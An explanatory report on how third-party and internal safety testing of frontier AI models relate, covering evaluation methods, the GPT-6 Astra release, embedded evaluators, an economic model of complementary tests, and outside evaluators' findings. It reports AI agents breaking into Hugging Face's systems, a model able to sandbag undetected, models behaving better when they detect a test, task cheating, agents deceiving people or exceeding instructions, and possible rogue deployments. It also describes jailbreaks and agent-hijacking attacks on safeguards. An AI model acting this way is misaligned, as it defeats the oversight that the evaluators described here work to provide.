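# Third-party AI evaluation as a substitute for, or a complement to, developers' internal safety testing

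## Who tests frontier AI models, and what does each tester see?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Their developers test them for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping someone make a biological weapon, and for dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving the people who supervise them. Testing by the developer's own staff is called internal evaluation, while testing by an outside government institute, nonprofit or firm is called third-party evaluation.

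Internal and external testing can affect each other. A developer that expects an outside laboratory to check a model for biological risks might shrink its own biology team and wait for the result, or it might test harder to avoid learning of a serious flaw from someone else's report. A second test may only repeat the first, or the two together may explain a result that neither tester could have interpreted alone. Much of this depends on what each party already knows, which differs greatly between them.

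### What a safety evaluation measures

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model is able to cause extreme harm, from alignment evaluations, which test whether it has a propensity to use such abilities harmfully. A model may know how to break into a server but never attempt it unprompted, so a capability result does not establish propensity. Some evaluations assess the company's safety protocols rather than the model, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

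The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the methods of the British government's testing body (UK AISI). The method that needs the fewest resources is an automated question set, in which a second model grades the tested model's answers against a rubric written by human experts. In agent evaluations, the model gets software tools and a task with many steps, often a "capture the flag" exercise in which it must find something hidden in a target computer system. Expert red-teamers probe the model by hand. Uplift studies are slower still, since they compare people who work with the model against people who have only existing tools such as web search. AISI arranges these methods in tiers, and a worrying result in one tier triggers the next. The light automated tier takes a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting, while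 the deepest tier can take several weeks.

A low score is weaker evidence of what a model can do than a high one, because the testers may have failed to draw out an ability that a determined user would reach with better prompts, extra training or added software. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested, and some evaluators told NPR that this could lead models to behave better than they otherwise would. A tester with more time and deeper access therefore has more reason to trust a reassuring result.

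### One model from training to release

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a useful case because the company documented the weeks before release in some detail. OpenAI's written policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets thresholds of dangerous capability and the safeguards a model needs once it crosses one.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) begins with a two-week pause in certain frontier training, including some of Astra's. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused the training while it tightened the isolation and monitoring of its training systems.

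OpenAI's staff also had to assess Astra's hacking ability. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that asks a model to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the benchmark's material might have leaked into the training data, the staff built a private version from 20 more recent serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unreported flaws during the test. In assessments led by human experts, it escaped the sandbox of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying machine. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so.

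At that level, the framework requires safeguards even for use inside the company. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new alignment evaluations that could block internal use, followed by a period of restricted deployment before employees could use Astra more widely as a coding agent. The company also reused the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face break-in and planted decoy targets around them. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards off, went for the decoys in 56% of these tests, while Astra did so in none.

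Outside groups had narrower jobs. The security firm Gray Swan worked with OpenAI on prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or document so that an AI agent obeys them. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with Astra before release but received four, as NPR found in SecureBio's disclosure. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Four days would be enough to run AISI's lightest tier, but not to complete its checks and write-up.

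OpenAI alone decided whether to release the model. On 1 September it judged that the safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough, and two days later it released the model, limiting the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Shevlane and colleagues had imagined in 2023 that, under mature governance, an outside auditor or a regulator might have to approve a risky training run. No such approval was required here. NPR reported in the autumn of 2026 that no law required third-party evaluation and that the European Union's AI Act only recommended it to large developers.

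Some outside testers get access earlier. In a survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that the assessors of its earlier model o3 had received early checkpoints (versions saved before the model was finished) as well as the final launch candidates. But Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, wrote that until recently outside tests had often used only the last checkpoint, shortly before release. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) concludes that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

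### System cards and risk reports

The public learns about this testing mainly from two kinds of document. One is the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. OpenAI was candid in places in Astra's card. It reported, for example, that the model's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that Astra could deliberately underperform in adversarial tests without detection. Within three weeks of publication, OpenAI had also revised a set of health-related scores because of a misconfigured test and expanded its account of what the alignment tests could not establish.

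Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 likewise collects the evaluations the company ran before deployment. The card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, includes a section on the release decision. In that card, Anthropic reported more misaligned behaviour than before in certain areas, including skill at concealing sabotage, but judged that none of it was serious enough to affect deployment. Readers get the result and the developer's judgement of it, but it is often harder to find out how the testers reached that result. NPR describes the detail in system cards as scant.

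A risk report is a developer's periodic argument about how much risk its models pose. Unlike a card, which covers one model, it covers the company's position at a given date. It also has to connect evidence to a conclusion, so outside readers have an argument they can dispute. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 report on catastrophic risk from models automating research and development. For that review, METR had material that was unavailable to anyone else who wanted to check Anthropic's argument: a version of the report that included five passages missing from the public text, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

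### What each tester knows

A developer's internal team can observe the model for longer than other testers because it can start with the first checkpoints. It can also ask the engineers why a training run behaved unexpectedly, and change the safeguards when a test goes badly. It knows which earlier tests failed to predict anything. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, reported in November 2026 that much of the testing still took place inside the companies. But an internal team lacks distance from its own assumptions, and OpenAI gives protection against "self-confirmation" as one reason for bringing in outsiders.

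Contractors and commercial testing firms have specialised skills. Gray Swan builds automated attacks on AI systems, and Irregular runs capture-the-flag exercises for OpenAI. Such firms can practise an attack technique on many systems, then use it for a client whose staff have never tried it. They generally see only what the client gives them for the job, and are less likely than employees to know how the model was developed.

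Government institutes contribute knowledge of threats. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says that modelling a route to harm often requires highly sensitive information about the people who might attempt it, and that state-backed evaluators are uniquely placed to build this information into tests. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI). Both work with developers under voluntary agreements, and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) presents the company as among the first to sign one. The institutes can also test models under conditions unavailable to the public. AISI ran cyber exercises with a model's cyber classifiers, the filters that catch hacking requests, switched off to measure the model's underlying ability, according to OpenAI's account of incidents in which models reached the public internet during outside tests.

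The nonprofits' particular advantage is that they can compare models from different developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a single exercise in which METR examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to the models' raw chains of thought (the working text that a model produces before it answers). METR could ask the same question of all four companies, while a developer's staff can inspect their own model as deeply as they like but ordinarily can't look inside a competitor's. SecureBio's advantage is its deep knowledge of biology, and Apollo Research's is its long work on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend.

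An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with access close to an employee's. The arrangement dates from the autumn of 2026 and is meant to combine an outsider's independence with an insider's context. Six METR staff at Anthropic have company hardware, office space and internal systems roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture.

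### The positions on record

Most organisations that have taken a position hold that internal and third-party testing should not replace each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, says outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal processes, because internal teams know their systems deeply while outsiders offer independent methods, specialist skill and a fresh perspective. The Forum represents the companies whose testing is in question, but the government's AI Security Institute takes a similar view. It expects independent tests to give a fuller picture of capabilities and safeguards than developers may get on their own, and stresses that evaluators without a stake can choose more freely which risks to look for. It does not think the science is mature enough for anyone to certify a system as safe.

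Shevlane and colleagues wrote in 2023 that there is no substitute for internal evaluation, because internal researchers have more context on a model's design and deeper access than outsiders can get through an API, the interface customers use to send requests to a model. Their argument also described how things stood at the time. The point about access has since lost its force at Anthropic, where METR's staff no longer depend on an API, but internal researchers still have more context on a model's design.

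Two further works describe limits of internal evaluation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that transparency is limited because developers can disclose only what they know. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) argues that internal evaluation is insufficient because outsiders cannot reliably judge whether a company's safety claims are accurate.

These arguments concern knowledge, skill and credibility. They do not rest on measurements of effort, such as how many people a developer assigned to biology tests before and after an outside laboratory began running its own. The AI Security Institute comes closest to addressing effort when it calls independent evaluations a critical part of "incentivising best efforts at improving safety", but it presents this as an expected benefit, not an observed one. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits work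 by CAISI and AISI with concrete improvements to its systems. This is the developer's own account of using outside findings, and it does not show whether its staff then tested more or less.

"Complement" in these statements also means little more than "add to", which is too loose because outsiders serve three different functions, according to the Frontier Model Forum. In confirmation, an assessor repeats or reviews the developer's tests, so the developer must have done its own testing first. In supplementation, outsiders provide expertise or staff that the developer is short of, so a developer could use them instead of hiring. In robustness, outsiders test the same safety claim by different methods. If the results agree, a developer might reasonably stop there, and if they disagree, it has a reason to investigate further. A single outside organisation may do all three for the same client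 in the same year.

### The arrangements of autumn 2026

After the Hugging Face attack, developers promised outside evaluators much more access. In an essay published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to pace frontier development, with embedded evaluators as the first step, and committed Anthropic to that step. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge and spoke of "employee-like access". Within days Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded partner, though NPR noted that Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to companies.

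On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence alongside President Trump. The signatories promised to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. A company can meet that last commitment with an auditor who does not work on its premises, so the Accord requires much less than the September pledges did.

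Anthropic was the first to act on its pledge. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that METR would get employee-like access. Anthropic cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it wants evaluators to see the material and share reasoned conclusions. It says it aims to close the gap between its own understanding of its systems and that of evaluators. Other evaluators, including SecureBio, are starting with lower tiers of access. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) three weeks later. Its access had narrowed the gap with the company, and it could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so the public could not see it.

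OpenAI followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors, each with a defined subject:

- Apollo Research has six people inside the company for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists what they will examine, including whether training rewards models for subverting their overseers and whether such subversion occurs during internal use.
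- METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date for misbehaviour that the company's existing tests and monitors may have missed. It also expects to assess the monitors.
- Transluce, a research nonprofit, has six weeks on site. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives its subject as OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations and how well they capture behaviour such as deception.
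- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce will inspect internal evaluations, so its task depends entirely on them. Goodfire's task looks more like the work of extra research staff, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought it resembled contract work.

Critics compared the programme with what Altman had said. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors may ask to speak to staff beyond the approved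 list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that the company tied the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, accepted that the Accord might plausibly require no more than this, and noted that the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge of 12 September.

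## What would make outside evaluation a substitute or a complement?

In the industry's loose sense, Transluce's work at OpenAI and Goodfire's are both "complements" to internal testing, but the word covers three separate questions.

### Three questions behind one word

For someone deciding whether to release a model, two test results are informational complements if having one raises the value of the other, and informational substitutes if having one lowers it. Separately, the developer's and outside evaluator's testing efforts are strategic complements if outside testing leads the developer to test more, and strategic substitutes if it leads the developer to test less. Regulators and the public, who mostly run no tests themselves, also want to know whether they can rely on one party's testing in place of the other's.

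Policy documents often answer all of these questions at once. The AI Security Institute's case for independent tests includes claims about information (a fuller picture of the model), effort (stronger incentives for developers) and reliance (verification of what companies say). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* combines the first two in one sentence, calling third-party assessment essential for building a more complete evidence base and for giving developers incentives to make their models safer. All three claims could be true, but each needs its own evidence.

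The same outside evaluation can be a complement in one sense and a substitute in another. Suppose a developer with no virologists pays a laboratory to test what its model knows about viruses. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) calls this kind of arrangement supplementation. The laboratory's result may be most useful alongside the developer's own tests of the model's safeguards, which would make the two results informational complements. But if the developer hires no virologists because the laboratory is available, the two organizations' efforts are strategic substitutes.

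In a replication, outsiders rerun the developer's test with the same prompts and scoring. A developer that trusts its first run learns little from a second, so the two results are close to substitutes as sources of information. But staff may test more carefully if they know somebody will rerun their test, which would make replication a complement to internal testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly argues that audits encourage better internal practices for assessing systems. A regulator who distrusts the developer might also care much more about the replication than about the original test.

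A case from OpenAI shows why the three questions need separate answers. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose parameters anyone can download, the company wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make it through further training. Few organisations outside the large developers have the infrastructure for such experiments. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company therefore ran them itself and asked outside assessors to review the methods and results instead of repeating the work. The review would have been worthless without the experiments, so as information the two were complements. On effort, the assessors' recommendations led OpenAI to change its training procedure, but this does not establish whether it did more testing in total than it would have done alone. On reliance, nobody could have used the review in place of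 the experiments, because the assessors produced no results of their own.

### Measuring what a second result adds

Economists value information by the decision it improves. Let V(A) be the average payoff to someone who sees test result A and then takes the best available action. V(none) is the payoff to someone who has to act without any result, and V(A,B) the payoff to someone who sees both A and B. The two results are complements if

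V(A,B) − V(B) > V(A) − V(none)

and substitutes if the left-hand side is smaller. The left-hand side is what A adds for someone who already has B, while the right-hand side is what A adds for someone who has nothing.

Rearranging the terms gives V(A,B) + V(none) > V(A) + V(B), which stays the same if A and B are swapped. So if an outside result complements an inside one, the inside result complements the outside one to the same degree. Reliance is not symmetric in this way, since a regulator may accept an outsider's test in place of a developer's but not the reverse.

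*Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) illustrates the two extremes with a guess about a random bit, a number equally likely to be 0 or 1. If two signals each reveal the bit, someone who has one gains nothing from the other, so they are substitutes. If the signals are instead two random bits, and the answer is 1 exactly when they differ, then one signal alone doesn't improve the guess. The two together reveal the answer, so they are complements.

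Between these extremes, an outside result that adds something may still be a substitute. Chen and Waggoner restate a classic theorem that free extra information never lowers the expected payoff of someone who reasons correctly, because they can always ignore it. So when OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes outside evaluations as providing "additional evidence", the description fits both substitutes and complements. The result is a substitute if it adds less to the internal results than it would have added on its own, and a complement if it adds more.

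### Why the decision matters

Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2013), in *When are signals complements or substitutes?*, call two signals complements only if each makes the other more valuable in every possible decision problem, and substitutes only if each makes the other less valuable in every one. If a pair of tests met either definition, that classification would hold for any decision the tests informed.

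They check every decision at once by using Blackwell's ordering to compare two auxiliary signals. This ordering ranks one signal above another when every decision-maker would do at least as well with it. With both sides halved, the rearranged inequality compares two lotteries. The first is a coin toss between seeing both results and seeing neither, and the second is a coin toss between seeing A alone and seeing B alone. Two results are complements if everyone would choose the first lottery, whatever they had to decide.

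Chen and Waggoner build on this work but think the requirement is too strict, because most pairs of signals fail it. Their example is a commuter who knows the temperature and the dew point. The readings are complements when the commuter is deciding whether to take an umbrella, because rain is likely when the two are close. They are substitutes when the commuter is deciding how warmly to dress, because either reading alone gives a fair idea of the answer. Similarly, the share prices of two technology companies are substitutes for an investor considering a fund that tracks the whole sector, but complements for one choosing between the two companies.

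They also prove that if the stricter test counts partial information about each signal too, signals are substitutes for every decision only in the trivial case where any one of them gives the decision-maker as much information as all of them together. Some signals are complements for every decision, such as the two random bits that settle a question only as a pair. Chen and Waggoner's own definition therefore applies to a pair of signals and a particular decision. An evaluator who asks whether outside tests complement internal ones has to specify which decision the tests will inform.

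### An illustration: capability and safeguard

An invented example shows how much the decision can matter. A model causes harm only if it has both a dangerous capability and a breakable safeguard. These two faults are independent, and each has probability 1/2. The developer's staff test the capability, outsiders test the safeguard, and both tests are perfect. The payoff is 1 for a safe release, −L for a harmful release, and 0 for holding the model back. The table gives the average payoff from the best decision at four values of L.

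| Cost of harm (L) | No test | One test | Both tests | Added by one test alone | Added by the other test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

At L = 1, the tests are complements. The chance of harm before any test is 1/4, so releasing the model untested gives an average payoff of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. If the staff then find a dangerous capability, the safeguard still has a 1/2 chance of holding, so releasing the model gives an average payoff of 0, the same as holding it back. The capability test alone is therefore worth nothing, because even a bad result doesn't make holding back better than releasing. With both results, the developer can hold the model back in exactly the one case in four where both faults are present, which raises its average payoff to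 0.75.

At L = 9 the same tests are substitutes. Releasing the model untested would lose 1.5 on average, so without tests the developer holds it back and gets 0. A single reassuring result is now enough to justify release. If the capability turns out to be harmless, the model is safe whatever the state of the safeguard. This happens half the time, so one test is worth 0.5. The other test adds only 0.25, because it helps only when the capability is dangerous but the safeguard is sound, which is one case in four.

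The two tests switch between complements and substitutes at L = 2. When L is between 1 and 3, a developer releases the model if it has no test results and holds it back after one bad result. The capability test comes out bad half the time, and holding back then avoids an average loss of (L − 1)/2, so one test alone is worth (L − 1)/4. Adding the safeguard test is worth another 1/4, because it lets the developer release in the one case in four where the capability is dangerous but the safeguard holds. The two values are equal when L is 2.

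Chen and Waggoner explain such switches by how far each result moves the decision-maker's belief and by where the payoff curve bends, which in this example is where the best decision changes. Release is worthwhile when the probability of harm is below 1/(1 + L), which is 1/2 at L = 1 and 1/10 at L = 9. A single result moves that probability from 1/4 to either 0 or 1/2. At L = 1 neither result moves it across the threshold, while at L = 9 the good result does.

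Their paper contains the same example in another form, and its payoffs, multiplied by four, match the table's row for L = 3. They use it to show that independent signals are not always complements. Such signals are always complements for a forecaster under two standard scoring rules, whose rewards vary smoothly with the forecast. The payoff from a yes-or-no release decision has a sharp bend, and near that bend one result can provide most of the value of having both.

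### How far the illustration carries over

Higher stakes don't always turn tests into substitutes. Suppose the staff test for hacking ability, the outsiders test for biological danger, and either danger is enough to cause harm. One clean result still leaves a 1/2 chance of harm, which is far too high for a release at L = 9. One test alone is worth nothing and both together are worth 0.25, so the tests are complements. A developer therefore has to ask whether one reassuring result could justify releasing the model, or whether it needs several.

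The illustration's pairing of capability and safeguard tests resembles real practice. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers usually assess a model's capabilities first, and assess its safeguards once the model crosses a threshold. That order makes sense in the illustration, where the safeguard result is useful only after a worrying capability result. But insiders and outsiders don't always divide the tests this way. OpenAI says that outside organisations working on cybersecurity and biosafety tested its models both with and without safeguards. If their tests were perfect, they would have both results, and the developer's own test would add nothing.

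Insiders and outsiders may miss the same flaw, depending partly on the outsiders' access. Because tests are imperfect, even repeating one can be a complement. Suppose a developer is 90% sure its model is safe and would release it at any confidence above 50%. Two tests each give the right answer 80% of the time, with independent errors. One bad result lowers the developer's confidence to about 69%, which is still enough for release, but a second lowers it to 36% and stops the release. Chen and Waggoner use these figures to show that two noisy readings of the same fact need not be substitutes. The example also helps explain why outside testers, as the Forum reports, usually replicate only results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.

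An evaluator's report can also contain both substitutes and complements. In another of Chen and Waggoner's examples, two signals both reveal the answer to one question, and each reveals half of the answer to a second. The parts about the first question are substitutes, and those about the second are complements. Whether the whole signals are substitutes or complements depends on which question matters slightly more, and someone who controls a signal can change the classification by hiding part of it. An outside report might likewise confirm a developer's benchmark score and contain an unexplained observation that only the developer's engineers could interpret. Classifying the whole report as a substitute or a complement would then miss most of what is useful in it.

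L also depends on who is deciding. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives misaligned incentives as one reason internal evaluation tends to be insufficient. A developer that expects to bear only part of the damage might put L at 1, which makes a capability test without a safeguard test worth nothing to it. A regulator that counts all of the damage might put L at 9, and if it can block the release, the same test is worth 0.5 to it.

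### From information to behaviour and reliance

Knowing whether results are informational substitutes is not enough to predict what the testers will do. At L = 9, a developer whose own test cost 0.1 would still run it alongside the outsiders' test, because it would add 0.25. Chen and Waggoner do predict behaviour from information, but in prediction markets, where traders earn money by moving a forecast closer to the truth. They show that traders reveal what they know as early as possible when their signals are substitutes in a strong sense, and as late as possible when the signals are complements. Those traders already have their information, so the result concerns only when they reveal it. A developer must first decide whether to run the test at all.

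The formula also does not settle whether a regulator can rely on one party instead of the other, because it assumes a decision-maker who sees the results and knows how far to trust them. Regulators often have only a summary written by a company with money at stake, so even an excellent internal test can be hard to rely on. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most third-party evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems, which makes it difficult for them to judge whether internal safeguards are adequate. A regulator therefore could not simply replace the developer's account of those safeguards with theirs. UK AISI wrote in November 2024 that the companies are "ultimately responsible for the safety of their models", which leaves the main burden with them even when a government also tests the models.

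Regulators may also rely on a developer's own testing out of practical necessity. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the external evaluation requirement in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign the code must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, with two exceptions. The first covers a model already proven to be comparably safe, since the existing evidence reduces what a new outside test would add. The second applies when a company has made reasonable efforts but still cannot secure an evaluator. The regulator then has to rely on the developer's own assessment, even if an outside result would have been most valuable in combination with it.

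## What have outside evaluators found that developers had not?

Outside evaluators have reproduced developers' results, corrected them, found flaws the developers had missed, and prompted them to recheck their own records. One review can do several of these. It also matters who learned something new, since an evaluator may tell the public what people inside the company have known for months.

### Flaws in safeguards

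Government testers have made some of the clearest discoveries, usually by attacking a developer's defences. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which operates a web browser and other software on a user's behalf. Early access helped US CAISI learn how the system worked, and CAISI attacked the product after its release. According to OpenAI's September 2025 account of its work with the two government institutes, CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws. The flaws looked useless on their own because OpenAI's other protections blocked attempts to exploit them. CAISI got past those protections by combining the flaws with an attack that hijacks the AI agent. The combination worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws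 within one business day.

UK AISI began working on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, before the release of ChatGPT Agent or GPT-5. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some protections removed, and the reasoning of the internal safety monitors. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded with engineering fixes, changes to policy enforcement and further training of its classifiers, and AISI then tested the result.

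Anthropic published a similar account the same month. Both institutes had tested successive versions of its constitutional classifiers, the filters that screen users' requests and the model's answers, before Anthropic deployed models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found ways to mislead an early classifier, which Anthropic patched. The testers also built a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across many requests. Anthropic responded by restructuring its safeguards to remove the whole class of weakness, rather than fixing only the reported flaw.

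All of this evidence comes from the companies whose products had the flaws, and neither company compared the institutes' findings with what its own staff found in the same months. CAISI's result is stronger evidence that OpenAI's staff had missed something, because OpenAI had already finished its pre-release testing and released the product. When AISI reported a flaw before a release, OpenAI's staff could still have found it themselves in the time remaining.

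Rival developers can also act as outside evaluators. In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's publicly available models, and they published the results on 27 August. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards around its models so that the other's tests could run. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with clearly harmful requests from simulated users more readily than it had expected, while OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's own models answered more questions but also made more errors.

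These tests already existed, and each company could run them on its own models. The exchange added tests designed by people with different concerns. Its effect is harder to determine. OpenAI pointed to improvements in GPT-5 on sycophancy, factual errors and misuse, but it had released GPT-5 three weeks before the results came out. Much of that work must have been under way before Anthropic's findings could have influenced it.

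### Outside tests that needed inside answers

Outside evaluators sometimes need answers from the developer before their results are convincing. *Progress Report* (2025) describes how METR, evaluating GPT-5 before its release, checked whether the model was underperforming on purpose. A second AI system reviewed GPT-5's written reasoning and found many cases of cheating on the tasks, but the review also helped METR conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. METR then sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that neither the measured capabilities nor the monitoring results were misleading.

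OpenAI's answers and METR's test of GPT-5 seem to have complemented each other. A reader could have learned little about the model's abilities from the answers alone, and METR would have trusted its test less without them. But METR had to take the answers largely on trust, so the combined evidence was only as reliable as OpenAI's answers.

METR relied much more heavily on inside information in its *Frontier Risk Report*, published on 19 May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models, along with non-public information about how their staff used and monitored AI agents and how fast capabilities were improving. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. METR examined whether agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It divided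 the question into means, motive and opportunity.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents that could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if the results were easy to check. They did significantly worse when a task required strategic judgement, stealth or a good model of an adversary. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

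It is unclear how much of this the four companies already knew. METR ran its own tests on the models they shared, so some of the measurements were new. But part of the evidence on motive came from incidents that the companies had privately reported to METR, so each already knew about its own. No company could have assessed all four on its own. METR also wrote a private report for each participant, which may have been more useful to that company than the public one, but METR's public summary does not record any change that a company made in response. In separate work, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal monitoring of its AI agents and found weaknesses in it.

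### The first METR reviews of Anthropic's reports

The longest public series of outside reviews concerns Anthropic. It began in October 2025 with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low but not negligible risk of autonomously contributing to a later catastrophe. METR saw redacted and unredacted drafts of the argument.

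In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6 twice, first using the version of 11 February and then a document that Anthropic sent on 3 March. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the later document. A reader who saw only the final text could not have told which parts had changed during METR's review.

The next review was more critical. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. By then, the models scored too high on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for the results to distinguish between them, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

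The most important question in the survey was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* objects that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 1% had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. Even if all 16 people had chosen that answer, the survey could not have shown that the chance was very low.

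METR had further doubts about how Anthropic conducted the survey. In the title and opening, Anthropic told staff that the survey would help decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety policy, and a heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might nudge people towards lower estimates. Anthropic then contacted the five of the 16 participants who had at first given a higher answer, but nobody who had given the lowest answer. Afterwards, it reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR received only summaries of these conversations. It had no reason to think anyone had come under strong pressure, but it pointed out that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than on a form.

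Anthropic's correspondence with METR also revealed a counting mistake. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. The correct count was 15 people who put the chance below 50%, some of them only after a follow-up, and one who hadn't answered.

METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument that even a perfect survey would not have closed. Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation of research, but partial automation could also speed up AI progress enormously, and this could bring about the same risks. For example, AI systems might do all of the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still choose the overall direction.

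Despite these objections, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It based that view largely on evidence from outside Anthropic's report, including its own evaluations and the fact that, after months of use, nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in a key field. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. Its rejection of Anthropic's argument was the more useful part of the review, and a verdict of "agree" alone would have left it out.

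The official review began on 6 March, and METR sent Anthropic its finished text on 27 April. METR wrote one version about the report as it stood and another that assumed Anthropic would make certain revisions, including correcting its description of the survey. METR also recommended that the survey use a larger sample, more neutral wording and an answer option for chances below 1%. It also suggested tracking metrics such as algorithmic efficiency, which might give earlier warning than a survey.

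Anthropic's own staff told METR about the missing answer, so it was not new to the company. METR noticed that the published sentence did not match what Anthropic knew. This is a real correction, but it is different from CAISI finding a flaw in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI had not identified.

### How fast was Anthropic accelerating?

By August, Anthropic was making a weaker claim about the same risk. Its *Risk Report* (2026) updated the company's threshold for the automation of AI research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic also acknowledged that AI was speeding up its work, but did not think AI had yet doubled the pace of research.

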